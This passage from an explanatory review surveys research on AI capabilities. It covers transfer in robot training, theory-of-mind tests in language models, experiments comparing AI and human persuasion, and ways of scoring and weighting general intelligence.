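| Tidying a spice rack | Unfamiliar kitchen | 32% | 71% |
| Tidying a dresser | Unfamiliar home | 25% | 50% |
| Clearing a table | New objects, such as kitchen tools | 53% | 63% |
| Packing eggs | Sorting them by colour | 57% | 78% |

The egg task is a clear case of semantic transfer, because the robot could already pick up eggs and put them in cartons, and it learned from human video which egg belonged where. Performance improved least on clearing the table, where new objects may need new grasps. The robot learned when to close its gripper from robot data alone, because the researchers could not reliably estimate from human video how far open a person's hand was.

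On the egg and dresser tasks, human video was nearly as effective as a comparable amount of new data from the target robot, which implies a transfer ratio close to 1. On the table-clearing task, data from the target robot was clearly better than human video. Data from a different robot also helped on that task, but less than data from the target robot did.

These benefits depended on the model's pretraining. With no robot pretraining, or with a quarter of the usual variety, the model could not benefit from human video. On the dresser task, human video gave no improvement at half the usual variety and may have done harm. With more varied pretraining, the model's internal representations of human and robot recordings also began to overlap, although this does not prove that the overlap caused the improvement. The transfer ratio between two tasks therefore also depends on the model's pretraining.

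Other systems from 2025 also reduce the need for data from any one robot. Google DeepMind trained Gemini Robotics 1.5 on several robot bodies and reported that skills demonstrated on one could work on another. Meta's V-JEPA 2 learned mainly by predicting what happens in internet video, and then needed less than 62 hours of robot recordings to plan simple pick-and-place movements.

Training on data from other robots can also reduce a robot's performance. In Fang and colleagues' test, the version of π0 pretrained on data from many robots completed 30.4% of the tasks, while the version trained only on the dataset for the test robot completed 48.9%. This may be negative transfer between robots, or the pretrained version may have needed different settings when the researchers adapted it to the new robot.

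### Damage to language knowledge

Robot training can make a model worse at following language. Fang and colleagues reworded instructions without changing the task. With less familiar verbs, SpatialVLA reached the right object 52.1% of the time, down from 100%. When the instructions also mentioned an object that the robot should not pick up, the better version of π0 completed 39.2% of the tasks, down from 63.2%. Yet PaliGemma, the vision-language model on which π0 is built, had shown considerable understanding when they questioned it about similar instructions before any robot training.

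They conclude that robot training erodes language ability. The results also fit a less drastic explanation, in which the model keeps the knowledge but did not learn during robot training to use it when choosing movements. Asking the trained robot model the same questions in words would help distinguish the two explanations, if it could still answer in words at all.

Researchers have tried several remedies:

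| Remedy | Result |
|---|---|
| Continue training on web data alongside robot data | Brohan and colleagues found that RT-2 generalised better than with robot data alone |
| Use a larger language model | Driess and colleagues found less forgetting in larger versions of PaLM-E |
| Vary the wording of instructions during training | In Fang and colleagues' test, π0 reached the right object 98.6% of the time with unfamiliar verbs, but its task success still fell from 56.6% to 45.1% |

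Fang and colleagues suggest keeping the vision-language model fixed, which would protect its knowledge. But Zhang and colleagues found that control gets much worse when the image encoder is fixed. Their preliminary training on robot movements partly makes up for this. With that training and a fixed encoder, Qwen3-VL-4B succeeded 45.7% of the time on SimplerEnv, compared with 56.3% when the whole model could change and had no preliminary training.

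### Whether a body helps with language

According to embodied theories of cognition, thinking depends on having a body that senses and acts. On this view, people understand "slippery" partly because they have dropped things. A strong version of the theory is that a system without a body cannot really understand language, while a weaker version is that physical experience would improve a model's language or planning, especially for questions about the physical world.

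If understanding means performing well on language tasks, language models are evidence against the strong version of the theory. A defender could reply that the models only reuse descriptions written by people with bodies, and that scoring well is not the same as understanding. That reply may be right, but it makes the theory a claim about what understanding is, which benchmark scores cannot test.

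The weaker version can be tested, because it predicts that robot training should raise scores on some language or planning tasks. The closest thing to support is PaLM-E, whose largest model learned from robot data and set a record on a test of questions about images that require outside knowledge. But that score does not show how much the robot data contributed. On language tasks, Driess and colleagues report that larger models kept more of their earlier ability, not that robot training improved it. Fang and colleagues' results suggest that robot training does harm, although they tested models trained to control robots and did not check for benefits on written questions.

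A fair test would train three copies of one model on the same text, then train one on robot recordings that include the movements, another on the same recordings with the movements removed, and the third on more text. If the first did best on written questions about physical situations, the information about movement would be the likely reason. This might not satisfy a theorist of embodied cognition, because a model that imitates recordings learns from somebody else's actions. A closer test would let the model act for itself and learn from the consequences.

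## How social cognition depends on language and reasoning

A language model might learn much more from text about social life than about handling objects, because people write constantly about what others think, want and feel, but almost nobody writes down how their fingers move when they grasp something.

Social cognition has three broad parts: reading social signals, such as tension in someone's posture; inferring what others believe and want, known as theory of mind; and interacting well with them. *Advancing Social Intelligence in AI Agents* (Mathur, Liang and Morency, 2024) divides it more finely, taking social perception, knowledge, memory, reasoning and creativity from a psychological model and adding social interaction. Most tests of AI social cognition cover only theory of mind, which is easy to test in writing and has its own scale in ADeLe.

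### A dispute since 1920

In 1920 the American psychologist Edward Thorndike divided intelligence into abstract (dealing with ideas), mechanical (dealing with objects) and social (dealing with people). Psychologists have disagreed ever since about whether social intelligence is separate from general intelligence. David Wechsler, who designed the Wechsler intelligence scales, thought it was just general intelligence applied to social situations.

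How closely social cognition is tied to language and reasoning seems to depend on how psychologists measure it. In 1978 Daniel Keating found that tests of social competence correlated no more strongly with each other than with academic tests, so they did not show that social competence was a separate ability. Martin Ford and Marie Tisak found the opposite in 1983, using measures closer to actual behaviour, such as ratings by teachers and classmates. Both results could be right if written questions about people mostly measure reading and reasoning, while getting on with people also requires other abilities.

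The same two positions exist for AI. On one view, social cognition comes with language and reasoning, because predicting what a character will say next requires keeping track of what the character knows. On the other, text is only a record of social life, and a model needs separate training or interaction with others who respond to it. The two views predict different things:

| Question | Comes with language and reasoning | Needs separate training or interaction |
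|---|---|---|
| Do models trained on text track beliefs? | Yes, and better as they grow | Only in familiar kinds of story |
| Does reasoning training help? | Yes | Little or not at all |
| What do social scores correlate with? | General benchmarks | Success in interaction |
| Does skill at answering carry over to acting? | Mostly | Mostly not |

### Tracking beliefs after learning from text

In the standard false-belief test, John puts a book in a box and leaves, and someone moves it to a basket. The correct prediction is that John will look in the box, because he doesn't know about the move. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, gave 192 passages with this kind of plot to 41 open-weight models. In half of the passages, John was present for the move. They compared the probabilities each model gave to "box" and "basket" as the next word after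 a phrase such as "John looks for the book in the".

Fourteen of the models (34%) were reliably sensitive to whether John had seen the move. The best model got 74.5% of the passages right, compared with 82.7% for people. The average across models was only 56.4%, and guessing would give 50%. Accuracy rose by about 8 points for each tenfold increase in parameters. The best model had 13 billion parameters, so a much larger one might match people if the trend continued. None of the models could reason before answering, which probably lowered their scores.

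Learning from text can also reproduce a human bias. Both people and models were more likely to attribute a false belief to John after "John thinks" than after "John looks in". The effect in people was within the range for the models, so patterns in language could explain it. But Trott and colleagues found that people were more sensitive than any model to what John had seen.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which researchers could separately read, from the internal activity of two 7-billion-parameter models, what a character believed and what was true in the story. Altering this activity changed the models' performance on theory-of-mind tasks, including tasks the researchers had not used to find it. Even fairly small language models therefore seem to represent beliefs and use them, which fits the first position.

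### One story and an altered version

False-belief tests have been famous for decades, so models' training data probably includes many of them along with the answers. In one classic story, retold in *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), somebody finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and, without looking inside, believes it contains chocolate. If the bag is transparent, she can see the popcorn, but a model that has memorised the original story may still answer "chocolate".

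Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, made changes like this and found that GPT-3.5 often passed the original test and failed the altered one. He argues that such failures should count for more than a high average score. That is sensible when the original tests are widely available online, but failing an altered test doesn't always mean that a model lacks theory of mind. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, changed the transparent-container story in small steps and found that models often failed to infer that someone who sees a transparent container recognises what is in it. A model could lack this common sense about seeing and still understand that people act on their beliefs.

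Newer models do better. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, wrote alterations that no model could have memorised. In one, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, closes it and labels it "nike shoes" himself. With reasoning switched off, Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains Nike shoes, then corrected itself when asked why. Across all 14 questions, Claude earned 71% of the available marks with reasoning and 50% without.

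No model fully solved the four questions based on two of the alterations. De Haan and colleagues suspect that these stories are easy only for someone who can picture the scene, which would make the difficulty partly perceptual. The scores are rough because there were so few questions and self-corrections received half marks.

### Whether reasoning helps

De Haan and colleagues think reasoning helps a model find the right answer more reliably, without giving it a new kind of theory of mind. Gong, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* that reasoning doesn't always make models more reliable. They compared models with and without reasoning on three tests. HiToM tests nested beliefs, such as what Anne thinks Bob thinks, up to four levels deep. ToMATO is based on conversations, and ToMBench covers a wide range of mental states.

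| Without reasoning → with reasoning | HiToM | ToMATO | ToMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o3 | 60.7% → 74.7% | 82.2% → 81.7% | 79.7% → 81.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 69.4% → 54.9% | 78.2% → 74.9% | 76.3% → 80.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, off → on | 55.8% → 48.1% | 70.5% → 64.8% | 67.4% → 72.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, off → on | 58.6% → 68.0% | 73.2% → 71.4% | 75.4% → 77.5% |

Reasoning raised every score on ToMBench, lowered every score on ToMATO, and had mixed results on HiToM. Gong and colleagues conclude that progress in mathematics and programming does not fully transfer to theory of mind.

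Some of the losses may come from the set-up, because the researchers limited outputs to 2,048 tokens where they could. DeepSeek-R1's errors on HiToM were concentrated among responses of 8,000 to 10,000 characters, which is about where that limit would cut off an English text, so many of these errors could be unfinished answers. When the researchers stopped Qwen3-8B's reasoning after 1,500 tokens and made it answer, its HiToM score rose to 70.6%, well above its score without reasoning.

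This explanation fits the ToMATO results less well. With reasoning limited to 1,000 tokens, Qwen3-32B scored 72.8%, still no better than with reasoning off. The Qwen rows compare a single network in two modes, so they show the effect of using reasoning, not of training a model to reason. The other rows compare different models, which may differ in more than their reasoning training. Together, the results suggest that reasoning helps with some social questions, but less reliably than it helps with mathematics.

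Direct practice on social questions can raise a model's score on the test it practices without improving its scores on others. In *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, Sarangi and Salam (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with reinforcement learning, using 900 examples from each training set. Training on HiToM raised the HiToM score from 44.4% to 82.9%, and training on FANToM, a test based on conversations, raised the FANToM score from 27.0% to 91.5%. But training on either one slightly lowered the score on the other, with transfer ratios of −0.13 from HiToM to FANToM and −0.07 in the other direction. On OpenToM, which was not used in training, all seven trained versions scored between 56.9% and 61.8%, compared with 59.2% for the original model.

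The gains on HiToM also look suspicious. After training on questions up to three levels deep, the model scored 94.2% on questions four levels deep, which should be the hardest, but only 73.3% on the simplest belief questions. It probably learned a pattern in how the stories were generated. Sarangi and Salam tested only one small model, and a larger one might learn something more general. Still, their results cast doubt on the idea that written social exercises can supply what reasoning training lacks.

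### Question-answering benchmarks and games

If the second position is right, social scores should correlate better with success in interaction than with general benchmarks. *Triangulating LLM Progress through Benchmarks, Games, and Cognitive Tests* (Momentè, Suglia and colleagues, 2025) checked this with eight open-weight models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. It compared their scores on cognitive tests with their scores on two question-answering benchmarks, MMLU (academic knowledge) and BIG-Bench Hard, and on several conversational games. In one game, Private/Shared, a model fills in a form with a service agent and has to keep track of what the agent already knows.

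The correlations are Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that two tests rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders.

| Cognitive test | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard | Private/Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.33 |
| Pragmatics (irony, indirect speech) | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.33 |
| Theory of mind | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| Emotional intelligence | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.98 |
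| Attribution and judgement | −0.07 | −0.14 | 0.40 |
| Social common sense | −0.21 | −0.29 | −0.04 |

Emotional intelligence fits the second position best. It also correlates at 0.62 with the Reference Game, in which one player describes a grid so that another can pick it out. Theory of mind correlates at 0.69 with a version of the word game Wordle in which another player comments on the guesses. But pragmatics correlates with the general benchmarks as strongly as logic does, as the first position predicts. The theory-of-mind test also correlates only weakly with Private/Shared, the game that most obviously requires theory of mind.

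Eight models form 28 pairs, so a τ of 0.29 means 18 pairs are in the same order in both rankings and 10 are in opposite orders. Correlations below about 0.6 are not statistically significant with so few models. The analysis also includes 77 correlations between cognitive tests and benchmarks or games, and about four would look significant by chance if nothing were related. Momentè and colleagues call the social results speculative.

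The figures do show that these social tests don't measure a single ability in these models. Pragmatics and MMLU put 27 of the 28 pairs in the same order, while social common sense and MMLU do so for only 11. Pragmatics and social common sense can therefore agree on at most 12 pairs, fewer than half. They fail the convergent criterion, so it may be wrong to ask whether "social cognition" as a whole follows language or interaction in this set of tests.

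### From answering to acting

A model could answer questions about beliefs without being able to use the answers. To check this, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, reversed the false-belief test. The model has to arrange for Sally to miss something, rather than read that she missed it. It sends characters in and out of rooms and moves objects until each character believes what the task specifies, and it isn't allowed to tell them.

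GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% of the 600 tasks and was the only one of six models to beat the human participants. However, its success varied more between settings, such as a hospital and a wedding. The comparison with people is imperfect because the people dragged objects on a screen while the models used text commands. Creating false beliefs was harder than creating true ones for both people and models.

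Slater and colleagues also asked the models ordinary questions about the same situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5's odds of success on false-belief tasks were about eight times lower when it had to act than when it answered questions. At that ratio, a model that answered 80% of the questions correctly would complete only about a third of the tasks. GPT-5 did about equally well at both. The gap can therefore close in a stronger model, as the first position predicts, though better planning may have closed it as much as better social cognition.

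The characters in these tasks don't act on their own initiative. Negotiation is harder because the other side has its own plans and may be bluffing. NegotiationToM, a benchmark built on bargaining dialogues, mostly tests whether a model can understand a negotiation, not conduct one. Evidence on cooperation is also limited. Mathur and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which language models did well at tasks with other agents in a simple grid world, while models of that period still had trouble with written social tests. Apparently, acting with others is not always harder than answering questions about them, at least in a simple environment.

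### What persuasion measures

Studies of persuasion provide much stronger evidence about behaviour towards real people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) covers 18,978 conversations from four experiments. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI model or a person, and rated it again. Elite debaters, including four world champions, raised agreement by 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did. The AI models raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

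In the fourth experiment, people could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence. Five to ten months later, the AI models' effect on political attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

Most of the evidence suggests that the AI models persuade this well because they know a lot and write quickly, rather than because they understand people unusually well. The models wrote 294 words per message, compared with 54 for the debaters. When the researchers limited the models to human speed and length, they lost their advantage over debaters who had practised against the AI. The limit also cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number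 of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, and the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%, so even knowledge may matter less than volume.

The slowed-down models still made more claims than the debaters. Coaching raised the debaters' average by 1.6 claims, or 54%, which implies about 4.6 per conversation. The debaters matched the AI with well under half as many claims, perhaps because they chose better ones or built more rapport. But when Hackenburg and colleagues adjusted for the number of claims, they found no statistically significant human advantage (the remaining difference was 1.4 points).

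None of this rules out social understanding in the AI models. Picking the claims that will matter to a particular person requires some idea of what that person thinks, and a count of claims can't measure that. The researchers had also told the models to use the strategy of providing information, so the models did not have to work out what kind of appeal would succeed.

A further experiment could separate the two explanations. One AI model would respond to what each person wrote, while another would present the same number of claims, just as fluently, in a preset order. If both were equally persuasive, their success would depend little on understanding the person they were talking to.

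## General intelligence as a superset of task classes

Many practical tasks, such as persuasion, draw on several abilities and so don't fit neatly into any one of the six task classes. General intelligence can be pictured as competence on a larger set of tasks that includes all six classes and many tasks outside them.

### The sets

Call the six task classes C₁ to C₆, and suppose that each contains only tasks that mainly demand one ability. Their union, U, contains every task in any of the six. The larger set is then:

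G = U ∪ B ∪ X

B contains tasks that need several abilities at once, such as helping a person get dressed. X contains kinds of task missing from the list of six, such as remembering a conversation for a year, and kinds nobody has thought of yet. Six abilities can combine in 57 ways (15 pairs, 20 triples and so on), so tests of the six classes alone don't directly measure performance on most of B.

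In 2017 a project by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, came close to listing such a set. In *Measuring the Progress of AI Research*, Eckersley and Nasser collected 58 problems from the research literature, with 134 metrics for progress on them. They nested problems only within subjects. For example, pedestrian detection is part of image classification, which is part of vision. Vision, conversation and games are separate top-level problems, and no problem called general intelligence contains them.

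Eckersley and Nasser instead represented the superset with a tag. They marked 27 of the 58 problems "agi", meaning that most capable people can do them and so an AGI could too. They also listed generality as a separate problem, whose only subproblems are transfer learning and a special case of it. Its metric is "Solve all other solved problems in this document, with a single system". A system could meet this metric without solving any problem that machines had not already solved.

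EFF's *Measuring the Progress of AI Research* (2017) therefore includes the idea of a superset but doesn't build its hierarchy around it. One gap is that none of its 58 problems involves physically handling objects. The page is now archived and has not been updated since 2017.

### From the whole to the parts, and back

Here, a system is competent on a set of tasks if it reaches a chosen standard on every task in the set. A system that is competent on G is therefore competent on each of the six classes, because G contains all their tasks.

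This inference depends on the word "every". Researchers usually report averages, which guarantee much less. If a system averages A on the whole set and one class has a share w of the total weight, the lowest score the system can have on that class is:

1 − (1 − A)/w, or zero if this is negative

A system with a weighted average of 95% across task classes must score at least 50% on a class with a tenth of the weight, but it could score zero on a class with a twentieth of the weight.

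The reverse inference fails even under the strict definition, because B and X contain tasks that are in none of the six classes. A program could consist of six specialists, each excellent at one class, and a router that sends each task to one of them. It would pass any test of perception, manipulation, language, learning, planning or social cognition. But it would fail if asked to lay the table for a guest who has just mentioned that she can't use her right arm. The language specialist could interpret the remark but could not lay the table, and the manipulation specialist would lay it the usual way.

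A better router could split the task into parts and pass messages between the specialists, as many real systems do, including PaLM-E. But the router would then need planning and some social cognition of its own to detect that the remark about the arm matters for the cutlery. The messages would also have to carry the right information, including the precise positions and angles needed for a grasp but not for a conversation.

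If the improved router succeeded on every task in B, its behaviour would give no reason to deny that the whole program was competent at those tasks. The thought experiment allows for building a general system from specialists, but it shows that testing them separately does not test their coordination. A real example is the gap Slater and colleagues found in some models between answering questions about beliefs and acting on them.

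The learning specialist is a possible objection, because if it could learn any task, including combined and unfamiliar ones, it would eventually become competent at all of G. Learning would then be less like one class among six and more like a way of producing the others. Legg and Hutter (2007) lean towards this view in *Universal Intelligence*, arguing that handling a hard problem immediately is a matter of experience, while intelligence is the ability to adapt and learn as quickly as the problem allows. The objection is weaker if learning is measured by the tests described earlier, such as inferring a rule from coloured grids, because a system can pass those and still be unable to learn to fold a towel.

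### Coverage is not correlation

How many kinds of task a system can do is separate from whether scores correlate across systems. Suppose many models take three arithmetic exams, and the scores on each pair of exams correlate at 0.9. The first principal component accounts for 93% of the variance, so the battery has a very strong general factor. But the exams cover only arithmetic, and a model that had the highest score on all three might be unable to describe a photograph.

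A population with no general factor can also contain a system that is as broad as the tests can measure. Suppose there are 64 systems, one for each possible pattern of passing and failing the six classes. Half of the systems pass perception, and half of those also pass language, as expected if the two were independent. The same is true of every other pair, so all the correlations are zero and no component accounts for more than a sixth of the variance. Yet one of the 64 systems passes all six classes.

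The strong factors found in text benchmarks are therefore not evidence that any model is general. A weaker factor would not show that models were becoming narrower either, because there would be no factor if every system passed every test.

### Average, product and weak link

Predicting performance on combined tasks takes some rule for putting abilities together. Three simple rules give very different answers for the same system:

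| Success rates on six abilities | Average | Product | Weak link |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six at 90% | 90% | 53% | 90% |
| Five at 98%, one at 50% | 90% | 45% | 50% |
| Five at 100%, one at 0% | 83% | 0% | 0% |

An average suits cases where strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another, as in an exam where only the total mark counts. The product suits a task with six steps that must all succeed. If each step is 90% reliable, the chance of finishing is 0.9⁶, or 53%. The weak-link rule takes the lowest figure, on the assumption that the weakest ability limits the result.

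The product is also accurate only if the steps fail independently. If the same difficult situations cause every step to fail, the chance of finishing can be as high as 90%. If no two steps fail in the same situation, it falls to 40%. The weak-link figure is therefore the best possible result for a system that gets one attempt at each step.

Systems that can check their work may do better. If a system detects every failure and gets one more independent attempt at the step, its reliability per step rises from 90% to 99%, and its chance of completing all six steps rises to 94%.

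How much the score rises when a weak ability improves also depends on the rule. For the system in the second row, raising the weak ability from 50% to 60% adds less than 2 points to the average but 9 points to the product. Raising one of the strong abilities to 100% adds less than 1 point under any rule.

### Matching AI systems to jobs

Few studies of AI state which rule they use. *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) is an exception. It uses a softened weak-link rule to estimate what AI systems can do and a different rule to match the systems to jobs.

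To estimate abilities, one study used two language models to rate how much of each ability 19,535 benchmark questions demand, on a scale from 0 to 5. The study began with 18 abilities, dropped two on which the raters did not agree, and merged the other 16 into eight because demanding questions tend to need many abilities at once. By these ratings, every question needs some language, 94% need some planning or simulation of actions, and 42% need some social cognition. Most of the demands are low, but questions that need only one ability seem to be rare, so a benchmark named after one ability usually tests several.

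For each ability that a question needs, they calculate a margin m, the system's level minus the question's demand. They combine the n margins as follows:

z = α − (1/τ) · ln[(e^(−τm₁) + … + e^(−τmₙ))/n]

The chance of a correct answer is 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The constant α raises or lowers all the chances together, and τ sets how much the weakest margin matters. As τ approaches zero, the formula becomes an average of the margins, and as τ grows, it approaches the strict weak-link rule. Suppose α is zero and a system exceeds the demand for language by 3 but falls short on planning by 1. Its chance of success is 73% with the average, 27% with the strict weak-link rule, and 42% with τ = 1, the value Prunty and colleagues use.

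They chose that value using 20 simulated systems whose true abilities they knew. The lowest correlation between estimated and true values for any ability was 0.61 with an average and 0.76 with τ = 1. But the simulated systems answered questions according to the same rule that the researchers then used to analyse them. The result shows that the method can recover abilities if the rule is right. Prunty and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show whether real tasks follow the rule.

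For the jobs, 410 employees chose their five most important work activities and divided 100 points among the abilities each activity needs. An AI system's suitability for an activity is the geometric mean of its ability levels, weighted using those points. This gives a result between the ordinary average and the weak link, which is the lowest level. If two abilities have equal weight and levels of 100 and 4, the ordinary average is 52, the geometric mean is 20 and the weak link is 4.

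Of the six systems in the study, Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most suitable for all 18 activities. When the researchers varied the rule over a wide range, it still came first in 17 of them. The choice of rule mattered little partly because most activities give weight to the same abilities, such as planning, memory and language. It could matter much more in a comparison between a strong all-rounder and a system with one serious gap.

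The suitability scores can be used to compare systems but not to estimate their chances of success, because employees rated how important each ability is to their work, not how much of it the work demands. A bookkeeper and a physicist might both give mathematics 40 points, although the physicist needs more advanced mathematics. The scores are also of little use for judging physical work. "Tool use" is one of the 18 activities, but the benchmark questions are mostly text and none requires a system to pick anything up.

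### Which component has the ability

Prunty and colleagues tested models without surrounding software, but note that such software can make up for an ability a model lacks. For example, a monitor that tracks things in the background can supply object permanence, the knowledge that things still exist when out of sight.

The software used to run a model, called a harness, can greatly affect its score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive environments without instructions, all of which people can solve. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which is not tailored to any developer, and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which uses OpenAI's features for controlling what information from earlier in a long session remains available to the model.

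The additional software may have supplied memory that the model lacked, or the model may already have had the ability but been kept by the Standard harness from working as its developer intended. The two scores fit both interpretations, but running other models with the same context features would help distinguish them. If much weaker models also came close to 100%, the software would account for most of the improvement. If they hardly improved, the result would depend on the combination of software and model.

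In the second case there may be no correct way to divide the credit between the model and the software. The software alone would presumably score zero, so it contributes nothing when added first, but it contributes 37.2 points when added after the model. Averaging the two orders gives the software 18.6 points and the model 81.3, but this is a convention and does not show that the ability belongs to either one.

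Saying which system has the ability is often more useful. The 62.7% figure is better for comparing models from different developers, and the ARC Prize Foundation treats it that way. The 99.9% figure describes what the model can do with software built for it. Neither figure shows that the model could manage an equally long task in a setting without that software.

Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, describe an engineer who enlarged puzzles from the original ARC-AGI without changing their logic. AI models scored much lower on the enlarged puzzles, which suggests that some failures on this reasoning test were failures of perception.

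### Weighting every possible task

Even with an agreed set of tasks, a single score requires a weight for each task. In EFF's project, Atari video games account for 58 of the 134 metrics and 46 of the 62 listed as solved. If every metric had counted equally, a general intelligence score in 2017 would have depended largely on performance at Atari games.

Legg and Hutter avoid choosing tasks by hand. They define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and measure it like this:

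Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, which may be a program, a robot or a person.
- μ is an environment, which receives the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. A game of chess is one example.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
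- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight, which halves with every additional bit.

This is the same kind of weighted average as Hernández-Orallo's formula for a task class, with E as the class and simplicity as the weight. Since E contains every computable environment, it includes combined tasks and tasks nobody has listed, so it covers both B and X.

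Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because they think intelligence involves preferring simple explanations. After 2, 4, 6, 8, most people expect 10. A more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the next, but 58 would be marked wrong on an intelligence test. An agent that generally prefers simple explanations will do well on the weighted average.

The measure gives specialized systems low scores, as intended. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue earns a high reward in one fairly complex environment and almost nothing elsewhere. A basic program that records which actions have paid off and usually repeats the best one would score higher, because it can exploit simple patterns in many environments.

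The same weights make the measure a poor guide to practical tasks. An environment that takes 30 bits to describe has about a thousand times the weight of one that takes 40. According to *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), almost all environments take more than 100 bits to describe, but the rest almost completely determine the score. A realistic kitchen would take far more than 100 bits, so an agent could fail at every household task with practically no effect on Υ.

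The weights also depend on the programming language used to measure complexity. Changing the language changes every K by at most some constant, which Legg and Hutter expected to be small for reasonable languages. But a difference of just 20 bits changes a weight by a factor of about a million. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that the choice of language can reverse the ranking of agents. They consider an environment that gives no further reward once an agent departs from one particular way of behaving. In a language where this environment has a very short description, it dominates the score. Even a program that always takes the same action can then score near the maximum, while AIXI, a theoretical agent with the highest possible score in the original language, can score near the minimum.

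A defender could restrict the measure to natural programming languages, but there is no generally accepted definition of "natural". K also cannot be computed exactly. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) describes the measure as a theoretical definition unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly.

### Ten equal weights

Hendrycks and colleagues start from people instead of from all computable environments. By their definition, an AI counts as AGI if its mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They give each of their ten components 10% of the score:

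| Component (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

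GPT-5 is more than a year old, so its 57% score does not describe the best current models, but the table still illustrates the effect of the weights well. Under the weak-link rule, both models score zero because neither can store long-term memories, so the score shows no progress between them.

The test weights its ten components equally, but this gives the six abilities unequal weights. Planning counts for 1% of the total and theory of mind for 2%, so a system that could not plan at all could still score 99%. A rough alternative is to weight perception (visual and auditory processing), language (reading and writing), learning (memory storage and adaptation), planning and theory of mind equally, leaving out manipulation, which the test does not cover. GPT-4 then scores 12% and GPT-5 scores 70%, a gain of 58 points instead of 30 from the same test results. *Definitional alignment before capability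 alignment* criticises the choice of weights, which greatly affects the scores.

Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights could be reasonable. They compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest parts, which fits a weak-link rule better than a sum. They warn that a system with a total of 90% but no long-term memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, so they recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total.

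"A Definition of AGI" warns about "capability contortions", in which a strength covers for a weakness. For example, a model with a very long context window can keep a whole project in view and appear to remember it, but this takes a lot of computation and eventually fails on work that lasts for weeks. Someone who evaluates whole systems might reply that the workaround counts wherever it succeeds. The disagreement is partly about how long a test should last, since a long context window and a lasting memory can look identical over an afternoon.

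Khoja, one of the paper's co-authors, gives a 50% chance that a company will release a model that scores above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. He and Hiscott think that most of the remaining gaps need only ordinary engineering, but that long-term memory storage needs a breakthrough. Because the score is a sum, a model could pass 95% with just over half marks for memory storage if it had full marks for everything else.

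## Modelling progress across several abilities

To forecast when AI could do a whole job, such as nursing, we need some idea of how all the abilities the job requires will improve. In *Modeling Progress in AI*, Brundage (2015) proposed modelling the abilities and the connections between them. Most forecasters at the time were asking experts for the date of "human-level AI". A single date is of limited use, partly because machines already far exceeded people in some areas by 2015.

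### Synergy and the difficulty of integration

Brundage's model has three levels, like Carroll's, but with individual tasks at the bottom. He adopted mutualism's idea that abilities help each other and added negative terms. A positive term between two abilities represents synergy, while a negative term represents how hard it is to put both into one system without making either worse. A forecaster would extrapolate each ability and then use these terms to estimate how easily developers could combine the abilities.

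The negative terms matter because many jobs bundle abilities together. A waiter, for example, brings the food and also chats with the customers.

Brundage also wanted models of progress to include computer hardware, research effort, training data and the cost of robot sensors and moving parts. He counted needing less human help as progress too, because a system that reaches a given score without expert tuning is more impressive than one that needs it.

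He didn't write equations for the interactions or estimate any of the terms. Researchers have since built some of the parts, including a common scale for models that took different tests, separate scores for a few domains, and growth rates for several kinds of task. The transfer ratios from training experiments are estimates of individual interaction terms. Some are negative, as when code training made a model worse at mathematics. But these ratios come from unrelated experiments on different models, and nobody seems to have combined them into a forecast covering all six abilities.

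### Four models of progress

There are at least four ways to model several abilities at once:

| Model | Assumption | Data needed | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate trends | Each ability grows at its own rate | Comparable scores for each ability over several years | Each ability continues at its recent rate |
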